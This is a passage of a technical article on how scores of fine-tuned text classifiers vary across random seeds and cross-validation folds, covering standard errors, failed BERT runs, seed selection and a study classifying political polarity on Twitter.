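# Reporting variance across random seeds and cross-validation folds in text classification, and judging claims of robustness

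## What changes when a text classifier is trained and tested again

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or liberal or conservative for a tweet. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use "classification" more broadly for assigning a category to any input, including recognising faces and sorting mail. Most classifiers today learn the task from texts that a developer has collected and whose categories, or labels, are known. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The developer then tests the program on labelled texts that were not used in training.

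Retraining and retesting a text classifier from another random starting point, or on another part of the data, usually gives a somewhat different score. A published score is therefore one draw from a range of scores that the same method could have produced. The width of that range matters a good deal when two methods differ by half a percentage point.

Many classifiers start from a model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a common choice. The developer adds a small output layer for the categories and continues training on the labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The new layer's initial weights and the order of the examples are chosen at random. A random number generator makes these choices, and the random seed is the number that fixes its whole sequence. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes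 a fine-tuning project in which the seed set the initial values of one added weight matrix and the order of the training data. The data themselves, the settings, the number of training steps and the test all stayed the same, so any difference between two scores came from the training.

Runs with the same seed, data and settings can still produce different scores. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) point out in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* that graphics processors working in parallel may add numbers in an order that varies between runs. The sums are then rounded slightly differently, which can change the score.

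### Scores, splits and folds

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right. F1 concentrates on one category and combines two shares. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true positives that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Republicans wrote 40 of 100 test tweets and Democrats wrote the other 60. A classifier marks 50 tweets as Republican and is right about 35 of them. Its precision is 35/50 = 0.70 and its recall is 35/40 = 0.875, so its F1 is 0.78. It is also right about 45 of the 60 Democratic tweets, so its accuracy is (35 + 45)/100 = 0.80.

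A split is one division of the data into training, validation and test parts. Developers use the validation part to choose settings or decide when to stop training, and keep the test part for the final score. A run is one complete training and testing of a model, with one seed on one split.

With a single split, the score depends on which examples happen to be in the test part. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into k equal parts, called folds, and trains the model k times, each time testing on a different fold and training on the rest. The reported score is the average across these runs. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, describe cross-validation as a classic way to estimate performance with less variance than a single split, though it requires training the model several times.

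### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Take five runs with invented accuracies of 0.82, 0.83, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. Their mean x̄ is 0.84. The standard deviation s measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Here n is the number of runs and xᵢ is the score of run i. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.0010. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.00025, and its square root is the standard deviation, s = 0.0158, which measures the spread of the scores.

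The divisor is n − 1 because the deviations are measured from the mean of these same five scores. The scores are closer to that mean than to the method's true mean, so the squared deviations are too small on average, and the smaller divisor corrects for this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, deliberately divides by the full number of questions when he computes variance over test questions. With 500 questions, the choice changes the standard deviation by 0.1 per cent. With five runs, dividing by 5 would give 0.0141, and dividing by 4 gives a standard deviation 12 per cent larger.

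The standard error estimates how far the mean itself would move if someone repeated the whole set of runs:

SE = s / √n

The standard error of the mean for the five scores is 0.0158/√5 = 0.0071. Halving it requires four times as many runs. More runs do not shrink the standard deviation, s, because it measures how much scores vary from one run to another.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range for the true mean:

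x̄ ± t × SE

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on n. For a 95 per cent interval from five runs it is 2.776, so the half-width is 0.0196 and the interval runs from 0.820 to 0.860. With many runs, the multiplier falls towards 1.96. The "95 per cent" means that if the procedure were repeated many times, 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true mean. This holds if the scores are independent draws from a roughly normal distribution. Scores from cross-validation are not independent, because the folds share training data.

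A paper could therefore report the same five scores as 0.84 ± 0.016, 0.84 ± 0.007 or 0.84 ± 0.020. All three are correct, but a reader cannot tell which quantity follows the ± unless the paper says so.

### Where the variation comes from

A classifier's score can vary with the random seed, the training examples, or the test examples. A new seed or new training examples can produce a different model, while new test examples change only the measurement.

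Eve and colleagues make this division exact. They call the average error of one trained model over the whole population of possible cases its population risk, and nobody can observe that figure directly. The variance of a measured score is then the sum of two parts:

Var(score) = average over models of Var(score, given the model) + Var(true performance across models)

A text classifier's score can change because of sampling noise, since one fixed model would score differently on another test set of the same size. It can also change because of training variance, where different seeds and training sets produce models that really are better or worse.

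A single run is enough to estimate the sampling noise in accuracy. If a model is right with probability p and the m test cases are independent, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √[p(1 − p)/m]. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The standard deviation of such a count is 5, so a lead of two questions is no evidence that the second model is better, even if both would give the same answers on every repetition. Estimating training variance takes more than one run. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on evaluating learning programs, says that a test has to take account of the size of the test set to cover variation in the test data, and has to run the learning program several times to cover variation from the training data and internal randomness.

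It helps to write the score of a run as a sum:

Y = μ + a + b + c + e

μ is the overall mean of the method, over all seeds and over all training and test sets of the given sizes. The term a is the shift that comes with this seed, b the shift from these training examples, and c the shift from these test examples, which may be easier or harder than usual. The residual e takes in whatever belongs to a particular combination, such as a seed that happens to suit one training set and not another, together with rounding differences. Each of the four shifts averages zero. The form follows Hagmann and colleagues, who write a score as a grand mean plus one deviation for each source plus a residual. Their own example has one deviation for the test sentence and one for a training setting.

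| What differs between the runs | Seed term a | Training term b | Test term c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | moves | fixed | fixed |
| Split only | fixed | moves | moves |
| Seed and split | moves | moves | moves |
| Seed and training examples, with one test set throughout | moves | moves | fixed |

The residual can change in every row. The second row is slightly idealised. With different training data, the same seed still produces the same initial weights, but the order of examples can't stay the same because the examples themselves differ.

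As an invented example, let μ be 0.840, and let one split have b = −0.004 and c = +0.010. A first seed with a = +0.006 and e = −0.001 gives a score of 0.851. A second seed with a = −0.005 and e = +0.002 gives 0.843. If the residuals average out, the mean over more and more seeds on this split will settle near 0.846 rather than 0.840, because every score includes the same b and c. The standard error will shrink towards zero, but that precision applies only to this split. Wang objects that some published evaluations repeat runs or change training seeds on the same questions, which leaves out the noise from the choice of questions.

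If the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

Var(Y) = σ²ₐ + σ²_b + σ²_c + σ²ₑ

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source at a time and warn that the measured variances do not simply add up to the total. One reason is that an experiment that changes only the seed measures part of e, the residual in the sum above, along with a. Every other one-at-a-time experiment also includes part of e, so adding the results counts some of the residual more than once. The training and test terms are also hard to separate when both parts come from one data set, since an example that goes into the test part is missing from the training part.

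Their experiment covered five tasks, two of them text classification with BERT. For each source of variation, they did 200 runs, changing the random choices for that source and keeping the others fixed. They varied the data with the bootstrap, drawing a training set at random with replacement and testing on the examples not drawn. Resampling the data changed the scores most. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance (a standard deviation less than about 0.7 times as large), and the order of the examples had a similar effect. On the three classification tasks, the spread from resampling was close to what the formula √[p(1 − p)/m] predicts, so most of it was probably sampling noise in the test set.

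*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports the opposite pattern. Its test had 1,000 items, which implied a sampling error of about ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different and the bootstrap changes the training examples as well as the test examples. But a developer with a new classifier has to measure the ratio rather than take it from either source.

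### The political-polarity study

*Detecting political biases of named entities and hashtags on Twitter* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has all of these in one table. The researchers trained classifiers to tell liberal from conservative text, using more than 1,000,000 tweets by US politicians. Most came from 585 accounts of legislators in the 115th and 116th Congresses, and the rest from Barack Obama, Donald Trump and members of the Trump Cabinet. The researchers labelled each tweet by its author's party, without reading it, counting Democrats as liberal and Republicans as conservative. A Democrat's tweet about the weather therefore counts as liberal.

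Xiao and colleagues' own model, PEM (Polarity-aware Embedding Multi-task learning), represents each word or phrase as a list of numbers, one of which is reserved for political polarity, negative for liberal and positive for conservative. A tweet's score is the average polarity of its hashtags and named entities (here, nouns and noun phrases), weighted by learned weights known as attention. Polarized PEM learns word context and polarity together. Complete PEM adds a second network that is trained to predict the party from the remaining numbers, while the rest of the model is trained to make that prediction fail. This pushes political information into the polarity number. Two further variants replace attention with a plain average. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and BERTweet, a similar model pre-trained on tweets, and trained small classifiers on two older sets of word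 representations, Skip-Gram and GloVe.

The researchers score every model by tweet and by account. The tweet-level score counts each tweet as one case. For the account-level score, they average the scores of an account's tweets, use that average to assign the account a political side, and count the account as one case.

Xiao and colleagues first used a single split, with 1,017,137 tweets for training and 127,143 for testing, and reported the best result from six seeds. To examine robustness, they ran a separate experiment in which they divided the politicians' tweets evenly and at random into five sets and held out one set at a time. They used half of each held-out set for validation and half for testing, so each model was trained on 80 per cent of the tweets and tested on 10 per cent. The five test parts together cover half of the data. The seeds differed between runs, but the other settings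 were the same as in the first experiment. The measured spread therefore excludes variance from the choice of settings, although Bouthillier and colleagues found that automatic tuning induces on average about as much variance as the initial weights do.

Xiao and colleagues also applied the trained models to "unobserved accounts", which were not used in training. These come from an existing collection of 2,975 Twitter accounts whose owners are not politicians but had identified themselves as Democratic or Republican.

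The table lists the accuracies from the robustness experiment, as printed in the preprint by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), which has the same title as the journal article. The figure after ± is the standard deviation.

| Model | Politicians: tweets | Politicians: accounts | Unobserved: tweets | Unobserved: accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-Gram | 0.7700 ± 0.0026 | 0.8833 ± 0.0113 | 0.5822 ± 0.0007 | 0.6561 ± 0.0053 |
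| GloVe | 0.7231 ± 0.0039 | 0.8575 ± 0.0205 | 0.5764 ± 0.0009 | 0.6387 ± 0.0073 |
| BERT | 0.8586 ± 0.0006 | 0.9963 ± 0.0034 | 0.6348 ± 0.0007 | 0.7182 ± 0.0078 |
| BERTweet | 0.8337 ± 0.0010 | 0.9828 ± 0.0077 | 0.6282 ± 0.0006 | 0.7752 ± 0.0176 |
| Polarized PEM, no attention | 0.7691 ± 0.0011 | 0.9721 ± 0.0244 | 0.6245 ± 0.0011 | 0.8062 ± 0.0191 |
| Complete PEM, no attention | 0.7955 ± 0.0009 | 0.9805 ± 0.0169 | 0.6259 ± 0.0014 | 0.8467 ± 0.0177 |
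| Polarized PEM | 0.8338 ± 0.0007 | 0.9841 ± 0.0030 | 0.6284 ± 0.0023 | 0.8463 ± 0.0063 |
| Complete PEM | 0.8332 ± 0.0006 | 0.9915 ± 0.0026 | 0.6472 ± 0.0030 | 0.8550 ± 0.0075 |

Most of the F1 scores are close to the accuracies. The largest gap is on the tweets of the unobserved accounts, where Polarized PEM has an F1 of 0.6865 ± 0.0020 and an accuracy of 0.6284. Xiao and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used for each fold, or whether they divided by n or n − 1. The most natural reading is that they ran each fold once, in which case each cell would summarize five scores.

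The two halves of the table show different kinds of spread. For the politicians, the seed, the training examples and the test examples all changed from run to run, so a, b and c all contribute to the ±. For the unobserved accounts, only the seed and the training examples changed. The test set stayed the same, so c had the same value in every run. A different sample of accounts could have raised or lowered every score in those two columns together, and the printed standard deviations don't include that variation.

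In all 16 pairs of tweet-level and account-level accuracies, the account-level spread is larger. Xiao and colleagues conclude from these results that "the models' performance levels are robust", but add that "the tweet-level performance levels are more robust than the account-level performance levels".

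## How far scores move with the random seed, and how many seeds to run

In the political-polarity table, the seed and the data changed together, so the table does not show the seed's own effect. Measuring that effect takes repeated runs on one fixed split, with a new seed each time. Reimers and Gurevych (2017) did this in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* for two programs that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. Both were LSTM networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. Their published F1 scores were 91.21 and 90.94 per cent, and the developers of the higher-scoring program had called it a significant improvement.

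Reimers and Gurevych trained the first program with 86 seeds and the second with 41. The first program's F1 ranged from 89.99 to 91.00, always below its published 91.21, with a median of 90.64. The second program's median was higher, at 90.81, which reversed the published ranking.

### How a seed changes a fine-tuned model

The seed controls the new output layer's initial weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each training step. Each step adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the model's error on a small batch of examples, often 16. Because the output layer starts out random, the early corrections it passes to the pre-trained layers are partly arbitrary. Every step builds on the one before, so small early differences can grow.

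Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated two of these sources. They used the large version of BERT, in which the new layer holds about 2,000 of 340 million weights. On each of three small tasks they combined 25 sets of initial weights with 25 orders of the examples, which made 625 runs per task. On a larger task they combined 15 with 15. All four tasks come from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests:

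| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 2,500 | 0.069 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 0.061 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 8,600 | 0.101 |
| SST: is a film review positive? | 67,000 | 0.0028 |

The CoLA score is a Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The spread on the three small tasks was more than 20 times as large as on SST.

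Dodge and colleagues conclude that initial weights and example order contribute about equally to the variation in scores. Their figures also show that fixing either one barely reduces the spread. On MRPC, it fell from 0.061 to 0.058 or 0.059. If the two effects were equal and additive, fixing one would have lowered it to about 0.043. Most of the variation therefore comes from particular combinations of weights and order.

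*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models trained from scratch. The standard deviation of the models' error measure was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each figure comes from five models, so the differences between them mean little. Either source of randomness alone seems enough to produce most of the spread.

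### Failed runs and small data sets

Much of the spread on the small tasks came from failed runs. On MRPC and RTE, the scores that Dodge and colleagues collected had two peaks, rather than the single peak expected from ordinary variation, and the lower one was near the score of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, call a run failed if its final accuracy is no higher than that of such a classifier, which is 53 per cent on RTE.

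Small data sets suffer most from bad seeds because training on them is short. Most researchers had blamed the small number of examples. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by drawing 1,000 training examples from each of three tasks and fine-tuning BERT with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, or about 190 steps, many more runs failed than on the full training sets. The researchers then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full set would have taken, which works out to 314 passes for the largest task. The spread in scores returned almost to its full-data level, and only one run failed, on CoLA. The average score was still lower than with all the data, which suggests that having fewer examples mainly lowers accuracy.

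In a failed run, the training error stays near 0.69, or ln 2, which is the value for giving two categories equal probability. Mosbach and colleagues found that the gradients, the signals that tell the program which way to move each weight, had shrunk almost to nothing in the lower layers. They traced much of the trouble to Adam, the usual method for updating weights. Adam scales its steps by running averages that start at zero and are too small at first. The original method corrects for this by multiplying the size of step t by

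√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

The factor is 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10 and 0.80 at step 1,000. The standard recipe for fine-tuning BERT omitted this factor, so the step size at step 10 was about six and a half times as large as it would have been with the correction.

Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table gives their scores over 25 seeds, in percentage points.

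| Task | Usual recipe, mean ± standard deviation | Best run | New recipe, mean ± standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 | 65.3 |

On MRPC and CoLA the best runs hardly improved, so the higher means came mostly from having fewer bad runs. The RTE row shows how a standard deviation can mislead. Under the usual recipe the standard deviation was a moderate 4.5 points, but the mean was below the 53 per cent threshold, so most of those runs must have failed with similar scores.

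Even after the repair, successful runs with almost the same training error differed noticeably on new examples. The smaller version of BERT did not show the original instability, so the spread measured on one model is weak evidence of the spread on another, even within the same family.

### Keeping the best seed

A developer who has run many seeds may want to keep the best model. The best of the 625 RTE runs by Dodge and colleagues scored 77.3, against 70.4 in earlier published work with the same model. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) treats the seed as another setting, like the learning rate (the basic size of a training step), and considers it safe to try several and keep the model that does best on validation data. He also approves of combining the predictions of models from several seeds by vote, and of varying the seed to measure how sensitive a model is to it.

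Bethard calls two other uses of random seeds risky. One is fixing a single seed for the whole study, which doesn't guarantee identical results and may understate what the model can do. The other is comparing models by varying only the seed, because the scores cover only a small part of the range each model could reach under other settings. He read 85 papers from 2015 to 2021 that mention random seeds and neural networks, and found risky uses in 48 of them, 24 of each kind. He thinks the count of single-seed studies is too low, because papers that used one seed often don't mention it and his search missed those.

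Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, reject choosing seeds after looking at results. They argue that this would be defensible only if the chosen seed could be relied on in practice, where there are no labelled data to check it. Whether the choice is acceptable depends on what the score describes. A developer who will deploy one trained model can reasonably pick it using validation data, because the model stays the same afterwards, but a claim about a training method has to cover the runs that other people will get.

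Even choosing the run with the best validation score is unreliable. For one of their two programs, Reimers and Gurevych found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between validation and test scores, and the run with the best validation score reached just 90.31 on the test. Evidence is mixed on whether seeds that do well on one task also do well on others. Dodge and colleagues found one set of initial weights that ranked in the top three on all four of their tasks. But in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) tested five seeds on 13 tasks and found none that was consistently better.

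The best score also rises with the number of attempts. If scores are normally distributed, the best of six averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.5. Xiao and colleagues reported the best of six seeds in their first experiment, so those results are probably somewhat higher than those of a typical run.

### Equal scores, different answers

Two runs can have the same accuracy but classify many examples differently. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, the published version of the study by Zhou and colleagues, measured variation in both scores and individual predictions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with ten seeds on six tasks from GLUE and six from the harder SuperGLUE. The standard deviations of the scores range from 0.06 percentage points on a task about duplicate questions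 to 16.8 on COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event. Both versions of the paper call these figures "variance", but the formula includes a square root. The spread on COPA suggests that some runs failed.

To compare single answers, Bui and colleagues define the consistency of runs A and B as the share of the N test examples on which they agree. Correct consistency is the share on which both are right:

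consistency = (1/N) × number of examples with y_A = y_B

correct consistency = (1/N) × number of examples with y_A = y_B = r

Here y_A and y_B are the two runs' answers and r is the true label. The reported figure is the average over the 45 pairs that ten runs form. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, mean accuracy was 68.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Consistency was 80.4 per cent, so on average two runs disagreed on about one example in five.

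Simple arithmetic can reveal some errors in such tables. If two runs are each right on 90 per cent of the examples, they must both be right on at least 80 per cent. In general, average correct consistency cannot be lower than twice the mean accuracy minus 100 per cent. The preprint by Zhou and colleagues reports an accuracy of 90.34 and a correct consistency of 52.33 for MRPC, where the minimum is 80.68. Its correct consistency for the CB task is also below the minimum. The published figure for MRPC is 86.79, which is possible.

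Tasks with two categories allow a stricter check. Whenever two runs disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

correct consistency = mean accuracy − (1 − consistency)/2

For MRPC, the formula gives 90.34 − 3.56 = 86.78, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. For RoBERTa on SuperGLUE's version of RTE, the formula gives 57.9 but the published figure is 64.58, so those results are best left out.

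Disagreement between runs can also spread the scores when no model is better than another. Suppose all runs have the same true accuracy, but in any pair, one run is right and the other wrong on a share d of cases. On a test set of m cases, chance alone then gives the scores a standard deviation of about √(d/(2m)). For MRPC, d is 0.071 and the validation set, which serves as the test set, has about 409 cases. The formula gives 0.93 points, and Bui and colleagues measured 0.89. The ten models may well have been equally good but made different mistakes, which a small test set could not average out. For QNLI, which has about 5,460 test cases, the formula gives 0.20 points and the measured value was 0.38, so some of those models probably were better than others.

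Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama3.2-3B, using LoRA. This method trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The spread was lower than RoBERTa's on ten of the twelve tasks. Consistency showed no such clear trend, and on MRPC it fell from 92.9 to 90.3 per cent even though the spread in accuracy also fell.

### Seed spread beside sampling noise

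The size of the seed spread relative to sampling noise varies widely between studies. Yuan and Zobel trained each of their models with 100 seeds, on financial sentiment, fake news and yes-or-no questions. They estimated sampling noise separately, by resampling the test results. For BERT on financial sentiment, the F1 score had a seed spread of 0.111 and a sampling error of 0.006. Logistic regression and other simple statistical models had a seed spread of zero or close to it, though a different training set would still change them.

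Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds as a baseline for predicting which arguments persuade people. They kept the split fixed and did not tune the settings. On UKP, a data set of paired arguments, accuracy was 0.697 ± 0.139. On another data set, from an online debating forum, accuracy varied little between seeds, at 0.510 ± 0.022, but recall varied widely, at 0.590 ± 0.256. Some runs must have called far more arguments persuasive than others did, though all of them were close to guessing.

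*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports smaller spreads for a classifier trained on labels from a language model. The standard deviation over seeds was 1.59 points with 20 per cent of the data and 0.73 points with 50 per cent. With all the data, four seeds gave accuracies between 86.8 and 86.9 per cent.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that training variation was about twice as large as sampling error. Its three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The sampling error of ±3.4 points is probably a 95 per cent margin, which would make the standard error about 1.7 points and the ratio closer to 2.5. In the low-scoring run, the model also left out the requested answer line in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two, so formatting failures may explain part of the drop. The model was a large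 text generator rather than a classifier.

The table shows these results on one scale. The sampling errors in the rows for Bui and colleagues and for Gong and colleagues come from the formula √[p(1 − p)/m].

| Study and task | Seeds | Score | Seed spread | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Zobel: BERT, financial sentiment | 100 | F1 | 0.111 | 0.006 |
| Yuan and Zobel: T5, yes-or-no questions | 100 | F1 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
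| Yuan and Zobel: BERT, fake news | 100 | accuracy | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Gong and colleagues: RoBERTa, UKP | 10 | accuracy | 0.139 | 0.010 |
| Bui and colleagues: RoBERTa, MRPC | 10 | accuracy | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 3 | accuracy | 0.044 | 0.017 |
| *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*: 20% of data | 2 | accuracy | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*: 50% of data | 2 | accuracy | 0.007 | 0.011 |

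Failed runs probably caused the very large ratios. In most of the other rows, the seed spread is between half and twice the sampling error. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), which covers models that generate text, also describes the two as similar in size and mentions one run that diverged.

A small sampling error does not show that a model is sound. One of the RoBERTa models that Yuan and Zobel resampled, a fake-news classifier, had a sampling error of only 0.006 in F1. Its accuracy was 0.67, its precision was 0.34, and its recall was exactly 0.50 with no variation. A model that gives every statement the same label gets these figures when precision and recall are averaged over the two categories.

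### How precisely a few runs measure the spread

A standard deviation from a few runs is itself a rough estimate. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where s is the observed spread and σ the true one. A 95 per cent interval for σ therefore runs from

s × √[(n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅] to s × √[(n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅]

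where the two χ² values cut off the top and bottom 2.5 per cent of that distribution. The table gives the limits as multiples of s. The last column gives the half-width of the 95 per cent interval for the mean, also in multiples of s.

| Runs | True spread: lower limit | True spread: upper limit | Mean: half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 31.9 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 1.24 |
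| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 0.20 |

Two runs give almost no information about the spread of scores across seeds. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* counts a gain from more data as real if it exceeds twice the standard deviation over seeds. Using 75 instead of 50 per cent of the data raised the score by 2.2 points, which passes because the standard deviation was 0.73 points. But that estimate comes from only two seeds, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.33 to 23 points.

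*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses three seeds, and its observed spread of 4.4 points gives an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true spread. Even if one model's spread is twice another's over five runs each, the true spreads could easily be equal. Bui and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that five to ten seeds are enough to estimate the variance. Ten is much better than five, because the interval's upper limit falls from 2.9 to 1.8 times the observed spread.

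The number of seeds also depends on the difference that a developer wants to detect. For two models with the same true spread σ and separate sets of runs, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses a standard formula for the number of seeds per model:

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

This many runs give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5 per cent significance level. With σ = 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per model, and 3.2 points takes about 40. But σ is itself uncertain, and with its limits of 2.3 and 27.7 in the formula, the number of seeds needed to detect 6.3 points ranges from 3 to about 400. For a classifier whose scores vary less, with σ = 0.9 points, detecting a difference of one point takes about 17 seeds per model, and half a point takes about 68. Running more seeds on one split does not reduce the uncertainty that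 comes from the choice of split.

### Why the formula fails when some runs collapse

The intervals for the spread assume a normal distribution, and a mixture of good and failed runs is far from normal. Suppose seven runs had an accuracy of 0.79 and three had 0.50. The mean would be 0.703 and the standard deviation 0.140, though no run would score near the mean. Gong and colleagues report almost exactly these figures for UKP, although their runs may have been distributed differently. Yuan and Zobel ran another model, XLNet, 100 times on financial sentiment and got a mean F1 of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.209. Two standard deviations above that mean would be 1.09, but F1 cannot exceed 1.

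Suppose a classifier usually scores 0.80 ± 0.01 but drops to 0.50 in one run out of five on average. Its true standard deviation over all runs is 0.12. Five runs include no failure about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The observed standard deviation is then around 0.01, and the formula gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.006 to 0.029, far below 0.12. The interval therefore misses the true value at least about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. If one of the five runs fails, the observed standard deviation rises to about 0.13 and the upper limit to 0.39, more than scores between 0 and 1 could normally produce.

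Failed runs need to be counted separately. If none of five runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If none of ten fails, the limit is 26 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure requires 14 runs if one run in five fails, and 29 if one in ten does.

For a classifier that trains in minutes, ten seeds are a sensible start. They are enough to estimate the spread of ordinary runs to within a factor of about two, and will usually include at least one failed run if the failure rate is 20 per cent or more. If a run collapses, it makes sense to fix the training first, for instance by using Adam's bias correction and more steps, and then measure the spread again with new seeds. Dropping the failed run would hide a risk that anyone else who trains the model still faces.

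## What cross-validation adds, and why fold scores are not independent

Cross-validation changes the training and test examples from run to run, so the training term b and the test term c in a run's score begin to average out along with the seed term a. However, b and c average out more slowly than they would across independent experiments, because all the folds come from one data set.

### Why fold scores move together

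In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on four of the five folds, so any two models share three folds, or three quarters of their training data. With ten folds, they share eight ninths. If the data set happens to contain few sarcastic tweets, every model learns sarcasm badly, and all the scores are lower than they would have been with another data set.

Each fold's test examples are also training data for all the other models. A batch of wrongly labelled tweets therefore lowers the score of the fold that tests on them and adds errors to the training data of the other models. In the political-polarity study, tweets from one account could also land in several folds. Keeping all of an account's tweets in the same fold would prevent this.

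Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, traced the variance of the average to three quantities. Let v be the variance of the error on one example, g the covariance between the errors on two examples in the same fold, and h the covariance for two examples in different folds. With N examples and K folds,

Var(mean error) = v/N + [(N/K − 1)/N] × g + [(N − N/K)/N] × h

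If the errors were independent, g and h would be zero and the variance would be v/N. As N grows, v/N shrinks but the weights on g and h hardly change, so even very small covariances matter. With 1,000 examples and 80 per cent accuracy, v is 0.16 and v/N is 0.00016. If g and h were both 0.0001, a correlation of less than one in a thousand, they would add about 0.0001 to the variance, raising it by more than 60 per cent.

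### The variance of a mean over K splits

The algebra is simpler for repeated random splits. A program draws a random test set of, say, 20 per cent of the data, trains a model on the rest, and repeats with a fresh draw. Unlike cross-validation folds, these test sets can overlap.

Let E₁ to E_K be the scores on K such splits. Each has variance σ², and any two have covariance τ. The variance of their sum contains K variances and, counting each pair in both orders, K(K − 1) covariances:

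Var(E₁ + … + E_K) = Kσ² + K(K − 1)τ

Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × τ

Here σ² is the variance of a single-split score when we repeat the whole experiment with a new data set, a new split and a new seed. The covariance τ measures how much the scores from two splits of the same data set vary together over such repetitions. As the number of splits increases, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second grows towards τ, which only more data can reduce.

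Eve and colleagues take this formula from a 2003 paper by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, who also suggested approximating τ as the test fraction times σ². This would be exact if a model's errors did not depend on which examples it had trained on. The table uses this approximation for a classifier with σ = 2 points and a test fraction of 20 per cent, so τ = 0.8. The last column gives the usual standard error, the spread of the K scores divided by √K.

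| Splits | True standard error | Usual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The usual estimate of the variance of the mean score is the sample variance of the K fold scores divided by K. This is too low because it treats the scores as independent and because the sample variance is itself too small. Suppose each score has variance σ² and each pair of scores has positive covariance τ. A shift that affects all folds equally does not spread their scores apart, so the sample variance averages σ² − τ. The estimate therefore averages (σ² − τ)/K, which is below the true variance of the mean by exactly τ, however many folds there are.

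The same algebra holds for the K scores of ordinary cross-validation, with h in place of τ. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) conjectures that the usual estimate is too low for folds as well, and that the error vanishes as the data set grows. That amounts to expecting h to be positive and to shrink with more data.

### What one run of cross-validation cannot reveal

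Bengio and Grandvalet proved that a single run of k-fold cross-validation cannot give an estimate of its own variance that is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

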